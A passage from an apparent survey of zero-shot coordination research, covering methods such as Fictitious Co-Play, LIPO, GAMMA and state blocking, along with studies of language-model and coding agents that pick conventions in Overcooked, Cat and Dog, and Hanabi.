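This choice changes the best response on the narrow road, where the payoffs are 2 for matching, −2 for colliding and 1 for slowing down. If a share p of partners swerve left, swerving left earns 4p − 2 on average. The best response is to swerve left if p is above 3/4, swerve right if p is below 1/4, and slow down otherwise. An agent trained with a pool of self-play drivers that split evenly between the two sides learns to slow down, and it will do so even in Britain, where p is close to 1.

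### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents through self-play, differing only in random seed, and saved three versions of each: the untrained network, the agent when it reached half its final reward, and the finished agent. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent as a best response to the whole pool. Different seeds lead to different conventions, and the early versions stand in for less skilled people.

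FCP agents did much better when their training also included the weaker partners. With a human proxy, they delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when they had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6, compared with 1.0. Varying the partners' network designs as well brought no further improvement.

The human study compared FCP agents with agents trained through self-play, in a population that trained together, or with a human clone. Each of 114 people recruited online played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every second game, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. Teams with an FCP agent delivered the most soups on average (p < 0.001 against each alternative), and people preferred FCP to every other agent (p < 0.05).

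In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agents also behaved more like people. People use both pots about equally, and the FCP agents used the pot they preferred 55.5% of the time, while the other agents relied heavily on one. A participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck.

However, the clone had little human play to learn from. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, less than half as many as Carroll and colleagues had, and trained the clone on half of that data. The study is good evidence that a varied pool can beat a small human dataset, but not that it would beat a larger one.

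### Partners with private preferences

Every agent in an FCP pool learned to maximise the game score, but people may want other things. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Distant Tomato, a kitchen where players can make onion soup or tomato soup but have to walk further for tomatoes. All the self-play partners learned to make onion soup, so the FCP agent never learned to help with tomatoes. When its partner started a tomato soup, the FCP agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

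*Hidden-utility self-play* gives each simulated partner a private reward,

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ records an event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights w are random. The partner learns to maximise R_w while its teammate maximises the game score. A large weight on tomatoes produces a partner that insists on tomato soup. The researchers removed near-duplicates and filled half of the 36-member pool with partners that had learned to maximise the game score.

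In Distant Tomato, the agents played with a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot. The hidden-utility agent scored 277.9 with this partner, while FCP and two related methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. No partner in the hidden-utility pool followed the same script.

They also assigned 60 volunteers to five groups, one per kitchen. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents, clearly preferring the hidden-utility agent. They then tried to score as many points as possible. All the methods did about equally well in two simple kitchens, but the hidden-utility agent did significantly better in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with several possible orders, it averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others.

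Yu and colleagues proved that any policy that doesn't adapt to its partner is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward. This is less informative than it sounds, because a hidden reward of zero makes every policy equally good for the partner. The practical benefit comes from the list of events, which a designer has to write. The method needs no recordings, but it still uses knowledge about people, since a designer who puts tomatoes on the list has already guessed that people may care about them.

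### Searching for partners and generating them

Different seeds can also produce many versions of the same plan. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, argue that rewarding agents for acting differently doesn't solve this, because they may find only variations of one solution. Their method, LIPO, looks for teams that cannot work with one another. In simplified form, team A maximises

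J(A, A) − α J(A, B),

where J(A, A) is its self-play score, J(A, B) is its cross-play score with another team in the pool, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Charakorn and colleagues report that LIPO found more solutions than earlier methods in several games with multiple goals. Agents trained with its pools were also more robust in a version of Overcooked with several recipes.

A team can exploit the objective by recognising strangers and refusing to cooperate with them, which lowers its cross-play score even if its normal way of playing would suit them. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, found that training for low scores in mixed teams produced policies that simply detected whether they were in self-play. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this the problem of handshakes and propose a method,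 CoMeDi, to discourage it. CoMeDi also trains the teams one at a time, whereas LIPO trains them simultaneously, which *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes can be unstable.

LIPO can also leave out partners that an agent needs to practise with. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which a complete pool has four policies, each heading for a different corner of a grid. This pool scores 36 − 48α under LIPO's objective, where α is the penalty weight. A pool that covers only two corners, with two policies for each, scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α.

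Instead of collecting a fixed set of partners, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained a model to generate them. Their method, GAMMA, has three steps:

1. One network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, that describes how a player behaved.
2. A second network learns to predict that player's next action from z and the game so far.
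3. Each new random z then produces a new partner, which may combine habits from several recorded players. The agent trains with a different one in every game.

The recordings can come from people or simulated agents. In a study with 80 people, GAMMA used games played by a simulated pool and scored 88 in a complex kitchen with two kinds of soup. An agent trained directly with that pool scored 64. But the model could not make up for a gap in its data. When it learned from a CoMeDi pool in which no agent used tomatoes, it never produced a partner that did.

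The best version used a small set of human recordings to choose which partners to generate. Liang and colleagues adjusted the model to the human games, calculated the average z for those games and drew new partners from around it. The resulting agent beat the strongest earlier method in each kitchen, by 60% in one and 43% in the other. In the more complex kitchen, that method was training with a human clone, which had lost to FCP in the study by Strouse and colleagues. Human data were useful even with an unlimited supply of simulated partners, because they helped to choose P̂.

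### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

An agent that has met many partners in one kitchen may still be helpless in another. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested FCP agents in 100 new kitchens, and they scored zero in all of them. The researchers' own method goes back to self-play but changes the environment in every game. It maximises

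E[Jₘ(π, π)], with m drawn from a large set of environments,

where Jₘ is the score in environment m. The partner is always a copy of the learner, but a habit such as "I take the upper square" is of little use when the squares keep moving.

The first test was a small grid game in which two agents must stand on different green squares. In the standard layout, the squares are equally far from both agents, so separate self-play runs settle on different assignments of agents to squares. The new method randomised the positions of the agents and squares during training but never used the standard layout. Agents from different runs still scored 0.931 in that layout on a normalised scale, close to the 0.955 of an agent that always responds perfectly to its partner. In most random layouts, one assignment is probably shorter than the other, which gives the agents a reason to choose it that doesn't depend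 on a private convention.

The researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens, and they excluded the five standard ones from training. They then recruited 80 people to play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agents had not trained in either kitchen, but they scored higher with people than FCP agents that had (p < 0.001). The cross-environment agents scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions.

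People nevertheless gave the cross-environment agents the best ratings overall and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned a general habit of staying out of the way. This can lower the score when the person has a poor plan, because the agent goes along with it.

Combining both kinds of variety did not work well. When the researchers added E3T's partly random partners to cross-environment training, the average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They think the harder task needs larger networks and longer training. They used an entropy bonus of only 0.005 throughout, so the study doesn't show whether varied kitchens work better than the high-entropy training that Forkel and colleagues studied.

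Changing the environment can't remove a convention that works everywhere. A driver who always keeps left will do well with a copy of itself on any road, but will still collide with a driver who learned to keep right.

### Making familiar routes unavailable

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create different partners without building new environments. They penalize simulated partners for getting into or near a chosen situation in the game, such as a cook standing on a certain square. The partners still have to finish the task, so they learn another way to do it. The main agent earns the normal reward and trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself.

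Blocking an essential situation, such as picking up a plate, would produce useless partners, so the program estimates how much each block lowers the expected score and gradually makes the most damaging blocks less likely.

The researchers tested the method in Overcooked and in a game where four agents have to reach four different goals. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. These are the average cross-play scores:

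| Training method | Four goals | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 77 | 32 | 41 |
| FCP | 236 | 107 | 166 |
| GAMMA | 146 | 74 | 142 |
| Cross-environment | not tested | 52 | 175 |
| State blocking | 957 | 168 | 316 |

All the agents tested in the four-goal game scored more than 940 when paired with copies of themselves, but only state blocking kept nearly all of that score in cross-play. In Counter Circuit, state blocking's cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 when the researchers removed the partners with blocked situations. State blocking also had the highest scores in all five standard kitchens in a study with 40 people.

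These results suggest that the kind of variety matters more than the amount. An untrained partner differs from a good one but has no plan to adapt to, while a partner that has to take a detour still has a sensible plan. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment. Their results also conflict with those of Jha and colleagues, who found cross-environment training better than FCP on average across the five kitchens. Kang and colleagues found that FCP beats it by a wide margin in Counter Circuit.

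### Can a pool cover the possibilities?

The number of possible partners grows as fast as the number of conventions. With only five signals, there are 120 perfect codes, and 32 partners who each picked one at random would use about 28 of them on average. Strouse and colleagues warn that FCP may need an unrealistically large pool of partners in more complex games.

An agent may not need to meet every combination of partner habits. If partners differ in ten independent choices with two options each, a random pool of 32 partners contains about 16 examples of each option. An agent that learns to respond to each habit separately could work with combinations it has never seen. This is plausible in a kitchen, where the agent can see a partner's route and choice of pot, but harder when the meaning of one signal depends on the rest of the code.

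Even training that covers every kind of partner does not guarantee success with each one, because the objective is an average score. An agent that earns 100 points with nine partners and none with the tenth still averages 90. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by giving the agent more practice with partners it coordinates with poorly. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred this agent to earlier ones on several measures.

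Adding more partners also doesn't help if they all come from the wrong source. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in the ten-lever game, a best response to self-play partners would choose at random among the nine equal levers. More self-play partners would not change this, because none of them would pull the unique lever.

The designer could add partners who do pull the unique lever. If they make up a share q of the pool, pulling the unique lever yields 0.9q on average, and pulling any other yields (1 − q)/9. The unique lever becomes the best choice once q exceeds about 11%. So whether the agent picks the lever that a thoughtful stranger would pick depends on how many such strangers the designer expects.

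### Learning who the partner is

Defenders of this approach can reply that the agent doesn't need to know the convention in advance, because it can identify its partner during play. If the lever game lasts 100 rounds and the partner always pulls the same lever, the agent can copy the partner's first pull and lose less than one point on average.

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) study a less trivial case. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or decline to guess and score zero. He then learns the number.

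If Alice uses a different signal for each number, Bob can decline whenever he sees a new signal and remember what it meant. Once he has learned three, he can work out the fourth. A perfect learner would therefore miss only about three of the 16 points, even though there are 24 possible codes.

A single agent trained with the whole pool didn't learn to do this well. As the number of partners grew, it learned a fixed strategy that worked moderately well with most of them. Ni and colleagues instead sorted the partners into groups that cooperated well with one another and trained a specialist for each group. During a game, their program predicts what the partner is trying to do, works out which group the partner resembles and switches to that group's specialist.

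This method matched or beat the single agent in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, both methods improved as the pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, but the specialists improved more. The researchers did not test the program with people, and the unfamiliar partners had the same kind of training as those in the pool.

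It is harder to work out what a partner will do when both sides adapt. Two people who meet in a corridor may both step to one side, then both step to the other. Treutlein and colleagues describe a remedy that Craig Boutilier proposed in 1999, in which the players choose at random until they succeed and then repeat the choice that worked. On average, they fail once before succeeding if there are two options, and eight times if there are nine equally good levers to choose from.

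Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose a driver on the narrow road will meet the same stranger ten times, and the stranger always swerves to the same side. A driver who guesses at the first meeting earns 0 on average there, then 18 by matching the stranger at the other nine. A driver who slows down and watches at the first meeting earns 1, then the same 18, for a total of 19. If a collision loses 200 points instead of 2, the average total for guessing first falls to −81, while slowing down first still earns 19.

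An agent can therefore rely on learning during play if its mistakes do little damage or if it can watch safely before committing itself. Overcooked usually meets the first condition, since a collision between cooks wastes only a few time steps. Learning during play is harder in Hanabi, where the third wrongly played card ends the game and a particular kind of hint may not come up again.

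## The view that language models already supply human conventions

People write down many of their conventions. Britain's road rules say which side to drive on, and Hanabi players publish guides to what their hints mean. Language models learn from a vast amount of text like this, and from text that shows how people label things, explain them and agree on plans. The models may therefore be able to pick the convention people would use in a task without any recordings of people doing it.

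Cicero, the Diplomacy program, also relied on a language model, but Meta had trained that model further on messages from human games. The view in this section is that general training may be enough.

### Turning an instruction into a convention

In an early version of the idea, a person still chose the convention. InstructRL, the method in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023), lets people describe in a sentence or two how they want an agent to play. A language model then turns that description into a preference for certain actions during training.

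They first tested it on a small game called Say-Select. Alice and Bob have five numbered balls, each worth +1 or −1, but only Alice can see the values. She says a number, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table and becomes worth −1. The natural plan is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and to end the game when she repeats a number, since she would only do that if no balls worth +1 were left. Many other plans earn just as much, and ordinary training settles on an arbitrary one.

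InstructRL gives the language model the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", tells it which number Alice has just said, and measures how likely the model considers each of Bob's possible actions. Bob then chooses

arg max [Q(a) + λ log p(a)],

where Q(a) is the reward he has learned to expect from action a and p(a) is the language model's probability for it. The second term does the same job as the anchor policy in piKL, but it comes from one sentence of instruction instead of thousands of human games. With λ = 0.25, an action that the model considers ten times as likely as another gets an advantage of about 0.58 points. That is enough to decide between equally good codes, but not enough to make Bob throw away a whole point. The language model was a small one and could not work out when Bob should quit, so he learned that from the rewards. All ten training runs arrived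 at the natural plan.

For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote two alternative instructions for the agent, one to play the cards whose colour its partner names and the other to play the cards whose number its partner names. A larger model answered yes-or-no questions about which actions fitted each instruction. Agents trained separately with the same instruction averaged about 23.8 points when paired.

Ten people then played one game under each of three conditions:

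| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden from the person | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The instructed agents played the same way whether or not the person had read the instruction, so the improvement came from what the people knew. This is good evidence that it helps to tell people which convention an agent follows, but weaker evidence that language models can identify which convention people prefer. The researchers chose the conventions, and the model only translated them into moves.

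### Two models, two "natural" codes

Two November 2026 studies from the same Oxford group tested whether language models can find a suitable convention by themselves. The first found that they mostly could not.

Hayler and colleagues used language models in two ways. A *text agent* reads a description of the game and chooses a move on each of its turns. A *code agent* writes a program for both players in a single pass, and the program then plays the game. The researchers told the models that their partner would come from an independent developer and asked them to score as high as possible with such partners.

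Both kinds did badly at Cat and Dog, in which Alice can either send Bob a free light signal or give up points to show him the animal. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer one code. It still chose "on means cat", reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob and called "light on = dog" the natural convention, since a light suggests an active warning. Both explanations sound plausible, but the codes were opposite, so the team lost 10 points.

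The code agents often matched the first item on one list with the first on another, but they disagreed about the order. Some put "on" before "off", while others put "off" first, treating it as 0 and "on" as 1. Alphabetical order can also differ if partners read the rules in different languages. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), the reverse of the English order. The programs averaged 9.75 points when the same model had written both players and −0.51 when different models had.

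A model might still have a stable idea of its own about which code is natural. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling text agents that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 had previously paid to show the animal in about 75% of trials, but now did so in only about 5%. In the rest, it acted as if it and its copy shared a code, but it had none. It turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the signal which animal it was.

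More capable models were not consistently better. The small model Qwen3-14B almost always paid to show the animal, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of the animal. Among newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid to show the animal in 74% of trials when set to reason at length and in none when set to reason briefly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did so in more than 11% of trials.

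Word meanings did help in some games. In Hint-Guess, one player has to identify a card in the other's hand by showing a card from their own. Sometimes the player has no card that resembles the target, so the partner has to reason that the player would have shown a closer match if they had meant another card. Text agents chose the same hint as people in every trial of the simpler situations and in 94% of the hardest ones. The code agents did poorly because they relied on alphabetical order or card positions.

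Even alphabetical order worked as a convention in a small card game where one player signals card 1 or card 2 by choosing action A or C. Nearly all the code agents matched A with 1 and C with 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.53 points out of 10. A method that ignores names, such as other-play, would have chosen the safe option and earned 8.

Names and rewards can also favor different choices. In another game, the players could coordinate on a lever that gave a slightly higher reward than the others or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-reward lever. Either lever would have been a good focal point if both models had chosen it.

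### Agreeing on principles in advance

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short statement of general principles that independent developers could all add to their agents' instructions. Like the learning rule that Hu and colleagues imagined car makers agreeing on, it doesn't specify how to play any particular game. Under the handwritten version, an agent must reject any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent must check whether an equivalent signalling code would have worked just as well, and whether two similar players could swap roles.

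With this statement in their instructions, text agents always paid to show the animal in Cat and Dog and earned 5 points with every partner. Examples of good play from three other games did not have the same effect.

The statement can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players can learn each other's code in the early rounds and use it for the rest of the game. Without the statement, GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71 points with a copy of itself, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80. With it, both averaged exactly 50, because they spent points to reveal the answer in every round. In a game with a bridge that cannot hold two players for long, some pairs got stuck because each player waited for the other to cross first.

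The statement helped code agents less. In Cat and Dog, the average score between programs from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, but scores in most other games changed little. The programs did change, but they often failed in situations they were not written to handle.

Hayler and colleagues also searched for better wording automatically. A language model proposed changes to the statement, and the search kept versions that improved cross-play in two games. The best version was a single sentence telling agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid those that depend on one unstated idea. Unlike the handwritten version, it doesn't ban arbitrary codes. Although the search had used only code agents, the new wording improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results as a text agent. The gains for other models were modest.

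### Writing a policy and revising it

In the second Oxford study, Chirra and colleagues used newer models and let them experiment. Their *coding agents* are language models that can edit files, run programs and see the results. Each agent receives a written description of the game and has two hours to write a policy, test it in self-play and improve it. It cannot access the simulator's source code, the internet or other runs' work. The researchers tell each agent that its policy will play with independently written partners, and warn it against private conventions. The finished program then plays without help from the language model.

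A coding agent that practises only with itself may avoid the private codes that ordinary self-play develops, because it doesn't have to choose the version with the highest self-play score. According to its log from one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners and found that some of them misread its signals, so it added a way to switch to a different signal if the partner seemed confused. It then checked that a partner that was merely slow would not trigger the switch.

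The results in Overcooked V2 were far better than those of any earlier method compared. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score between separate runs.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training | Best cross-play score of an earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
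| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

In the two Grounded Coordination kitchens, the coding agents had lower self-play scores than ordinary self-play agents, probably because they press the button that reveals the recipe. In the simple version, GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points lower in self-play but 192 points higher in cross-play.

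The Test-Time kitchens have no such button, so the cooks have to work out a code during the game. In one program by GPT-6 Astra, the cook who knows the recipe signals by placing an object on a counter, then watches which ingredient the partner puts in the pot. The cook reuses signals that led to the right ingredient and tries new ones if the partner does nothing. If the signal changes after cooking has started, the partner treats the change as a correction and may put the finished dish aside instead of delivering it.

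Claude Fable 5.1 found different solutions. In one of its programs, the cook considers 17 possible meanings of the partner's position and direction, including that they mean nothing. In another, a cook who has food ready but has never received a usable signal offers the partner an empty plate. The partner can see the recipe, so it can fill the plate with the right dish and pass it back. Like the agents in the previous section, these programs learn about their partners during play, but they do not practise with a pool of simulated partners.

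Claude Fable 5.1 reached a cross-play score of 6.9 and GPT-6 Astra reached 6.5 in the card game Yokai when agents had to remember the colours. Other-play scored 0.0 in the same version, and pairs of people averaged 5.7, though over only 25 games. With sixteen cards that the agents did not have to remember, both models scored 8.0, while ordinary self-play training again scored 0.0.

Programs written by different models also worked well together. In every version of Overcooked V2 and Yokai that Chirra and colleagues tested this way, mixed pairs beat the best earlier cross-play score. The strongest combination was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, from rival companies. Weaker models did much worse. For example, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54 in self-play and 8 in cross-play in the simple Test-Time kitchen.

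### Why the two studies reached different results

Better models explain much of the difference. Chirra and colleagues repeated the earlier procedure by having three OpenAI models write their programs in a single pass, without tools or feedback. GPT-6 Astra still beat the best reinforcement learning method in nine of ten environments, all except Hanabi. In the wide Demo Cook kitchen, its single-pass programs scored 186 in cross-play, compared with 7 for GPT-5.6 Luna's.

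Revision also helped, raising the cross-play score above that of the agent's first attempt in all 30 combinations of model and environment, and above the single-pass score in 25. GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 7 to 110 in the wide Demo Cook kitchen. Access to tools made little difference without feedback from test games. The first attempts of agents with tools beat single-pass programs in only eight of the 30 combinations.

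The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, stronger models scored higher but also had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because they were better at inventing private conventions. A developer who wants an agent to work with strangers therefore has to ask for that explicitly.

However, the two studies also used different games. A cook in Overcooked can see what a partner does and correct a misunderstanding, while Alice in Cat and Dog can send only one signal. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely found the safe solution to Cat and Dog as a text agent, but its programs had a cross-play score of 155 in the simple Test-Time kitchen. Chirra and colleagues did not test coding agents on Cat and Dog, so their results do not show whether a coding agent would avoid an arbitrary signaling code when it cannot test that code on its partner.

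### Following a written convention in Hanabi

Hanabi players often agree to use the written conventions of a community called the H-group. At the beginner level, a player's *chop* is their oldest card that has not received a hint, and it is normally the next card they discard. A hint usually means "play this card", but a hint that includes the chop may mean "keep this card, because we need it".

Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the written guide to these conventions, then tested the programs the agents wrote with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the same guide, and with the AH2AC2 bots, which learned from human games.

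| Model | Will-Hanabi bot, without guide | Will-Hanabi bot, with guide | Human-trained bots, without guide | Human-trained bots, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |

The Will-Hanabi bot averages 21.05 with a copy of itself, so Claude Fable 5.1 was almost as good a partner for the bot as that copy. A written convention helps only with partners who use it, and the guide made no consistent difference with the human-trained bots, probably because the people whose games they learned from did not all follow it.

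The agents also learned a difficult move called the *finesse*. In a three-player game, one player gives a hint about a card that can't be played until another card is on the table. The next player infers that they must be holding the missing card and plays it without a hint about it. The third player can then play the hinted card. GPT-6 Astra's programs started a finesse at 43% of opportunities with the guide and at less than 1% without it. The other two players completed the sequence at 32% of opportunities with the guide and never without it.

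Weaker models could not turn the guide into a working program. GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54 when it received the guide, and the older GPT-5.5's fell from 16.76 to 11.40.

Even the best coding agents scored only about 21 or 22 with their own copies, well below the 24 points or more that neural networks can reach through self-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long series of hints implies. They therefore combined the two methods by training a neural network to minimise

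L = L_SP + λ L_CE, with L_CE = −E[log π(a_code | h)].

L_SP is the usual self-play loss, which falls as the team's reward rises. The second term is small when the network π gives a high probability to a_code, the action the coding agent's program would choose after the same history h. The number λ sets the strength of the imitation and was 0.2 in these experiments. Training also used a high entropy bonus.

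The imitation term has the same form as the one in observationally augmented self-play, but here a program can provide an example in any situation the network reaches, so the examples never run out.

The hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 24.28 in self-play and 24.14 in cross-play. It averaged 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, more than the bot scores with a copy of itself. With the human-trained bots it averaged 21.75, almost four points more than the programs it had imitated. Self-play thus made the network more skilled than the programs, while imitation kept it close to a convention that worked with its partners.

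The advantage did not extend to larger teams. With four players, the hybrid and the original programs did about equally well with the Will-Hanabi bot, scoring 22.28 and 22.40. With five players, the hybrid did slightly worse, at 20.03 compared with 20.91.

### Does pretraining count as human data?

Language models acquire most of their knowledge during *pretraining*, when they learn to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it written by people. Defenders of human data can therefore argue that the coding agents use the same remedy as a behaviour clone, with data gathered in advance and for no particular task. They can argue this even though the agents seem to coordinate without human data by the standards of the earlier sections, since they received no recordings of people playing Overcooked V2 or Yokai, and their only human material for Hanabi was a written guide.

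The Hanabi results fit this argument well. Chirra and colleagues asked four models about the H-group conventions without showing them the guide. The models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the rules and 42% to 75% for applying them to examples. Some of what looked like coordination with an unfamiliar bot may therefore have come from remembering the conventions the bot follows. GPT-5.6 Sol was the worst at applying the rules and also had the lowest score when the models played with the Will-Hanabi bot without a guide. But only three of the models took both tests, so this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

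Memorization of the benchmark is a less convincing explanation for the results in Overcooked V2. The two Claude models could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any, and it scored zero on questions about their layouts and the coordination problem in each. Its programs still beat every earlier method, and across all the environments in the study they ranked almost as high in cross-play as Claude Fable 5.1's. If the results had depended mainly on knowing the benchmark, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 should have been much larger.

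Chirra and colleagues also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, for which no published solutions existed.

| Method | Block Grid, self-play / cross-play | Pipeline Cook, self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 90 / 31 | 80 / 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 / 66 | 81 / 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 / 64 | 80 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 / 69 | 77 / 73 |

The coding agents' performance dropped little when they changed partners, which would be hard to explain if they had only memorised solutions to the old kitchens. But they could still use general knowledge about how people work together in a new kitchen. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs for Pipeline Cook makes a cook with an empty plate give way to one carrying a finished dish. A person might do this out of courtesy, but it is also an efficient way to earn points. We can't tell from the program alone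 whether the model derived the rule from the rewards or learned it from human writing.

A model's failure to name a kitchen is also imperfect evidence, because the model may use information that it cannot recall when asked. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge from pretraining may help their agents coordinate, and say that measuring exactly how much it helps is beyond the scope of their study. They add that people working with strangers also draw on a shared understanding of what actions mean.

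That reply is reasonable if the goal is to work with people. However, the original version of zero-shot coordination rules out shared names, and two models that have read much of the same text certainly have them. By that standard, the models have had a form of prior agreement. Two people who grew up in the same country have had one too, and an agent meant to help them would do better if it knew what they know.

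Cloning Hanabi players took a huge archive of games, while the coding agents needed a guide that a beginner could read. But text can replace recordings only for habits that people have written down, and they may not have written down conventions they don't notice, as in Burge's example. A fairer test of pretraining would use a habit that is common in human play but nobody has written about. If coding agents adopted it without seeing people play, they would have inferred it from more general knowledge. If they settled on a different habit, they might coordinate perfectly with one another and still get in people's way.

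## How often incompatible conventions matter in practice

If most useful tasks depend little on conventions, self-play may be good enough for them, and developers would not need to collect human data or design new training rules. The evidence from games is mixed. Self-play reached superhuman strength in six-player poker, but agents from two runs of DORA could not work together in Diplomacy. A low cross-play score doesn't prove that conventions are incompatible, because agents can fail with a new partner for other reasons.

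### Three causes of failure

Gessler and colleagues separate three causes of coordination failure. An agent may lack skill because its training was unstable or stopped at a mediocre strategy. It may be skilled but meet a situation that never came up in training, such as when its partner takes a slightly different route. Or the partners may follow incompatible conventions, so that each acts sensibly but together they fail. More training can fix a lack of skill, and more varied training can fix unfamiliarity, but neither reveals which of several equally good conventions a partner follows.

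Unfamiliar conventions can look exactly like incompatible ones, as Gessler and colleagues show with the Button Game, a variant of Cat and Dog. Alice sees the animal and presses any one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal.

Alice and Bob need no convention, since Bob can always read the answer from the bulb. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, the agents succeeded only with their own partners. Each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs that his Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

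### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

Gessler and colleagues suspected a similar problem in the original Overcooked after playing with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person could disrupt the agents by leaving plates on several counters. Some agents then stood in a corner or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, although they could carry out every step needed to make another soup.

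To measure the effect, the researchers trained ten agents by self-play, repeatedly paired them all with one another, and saved every tenth situation from these mixed games. Each agent then resumed training with a copy of itself, but started its games from the saved situations. This let it practise in kitchens left by other agents without ever training with them. A comparison group had the same amount of ordinary self-play.

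| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner / cross-play | Gap | Saved situations: own partner / cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

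Two of the five kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, cross-play scores rose sharply and no pairing failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations causes most of the gap, and that the original Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

That conclusion fits Forced Coordination very well and the other two kitchens less well. Together, the three gaps shrank by a little over half. The largest remaining gap is in Coordination Ring, where cooks can go round the loop in either direction, so their conventions could plausibly clash.

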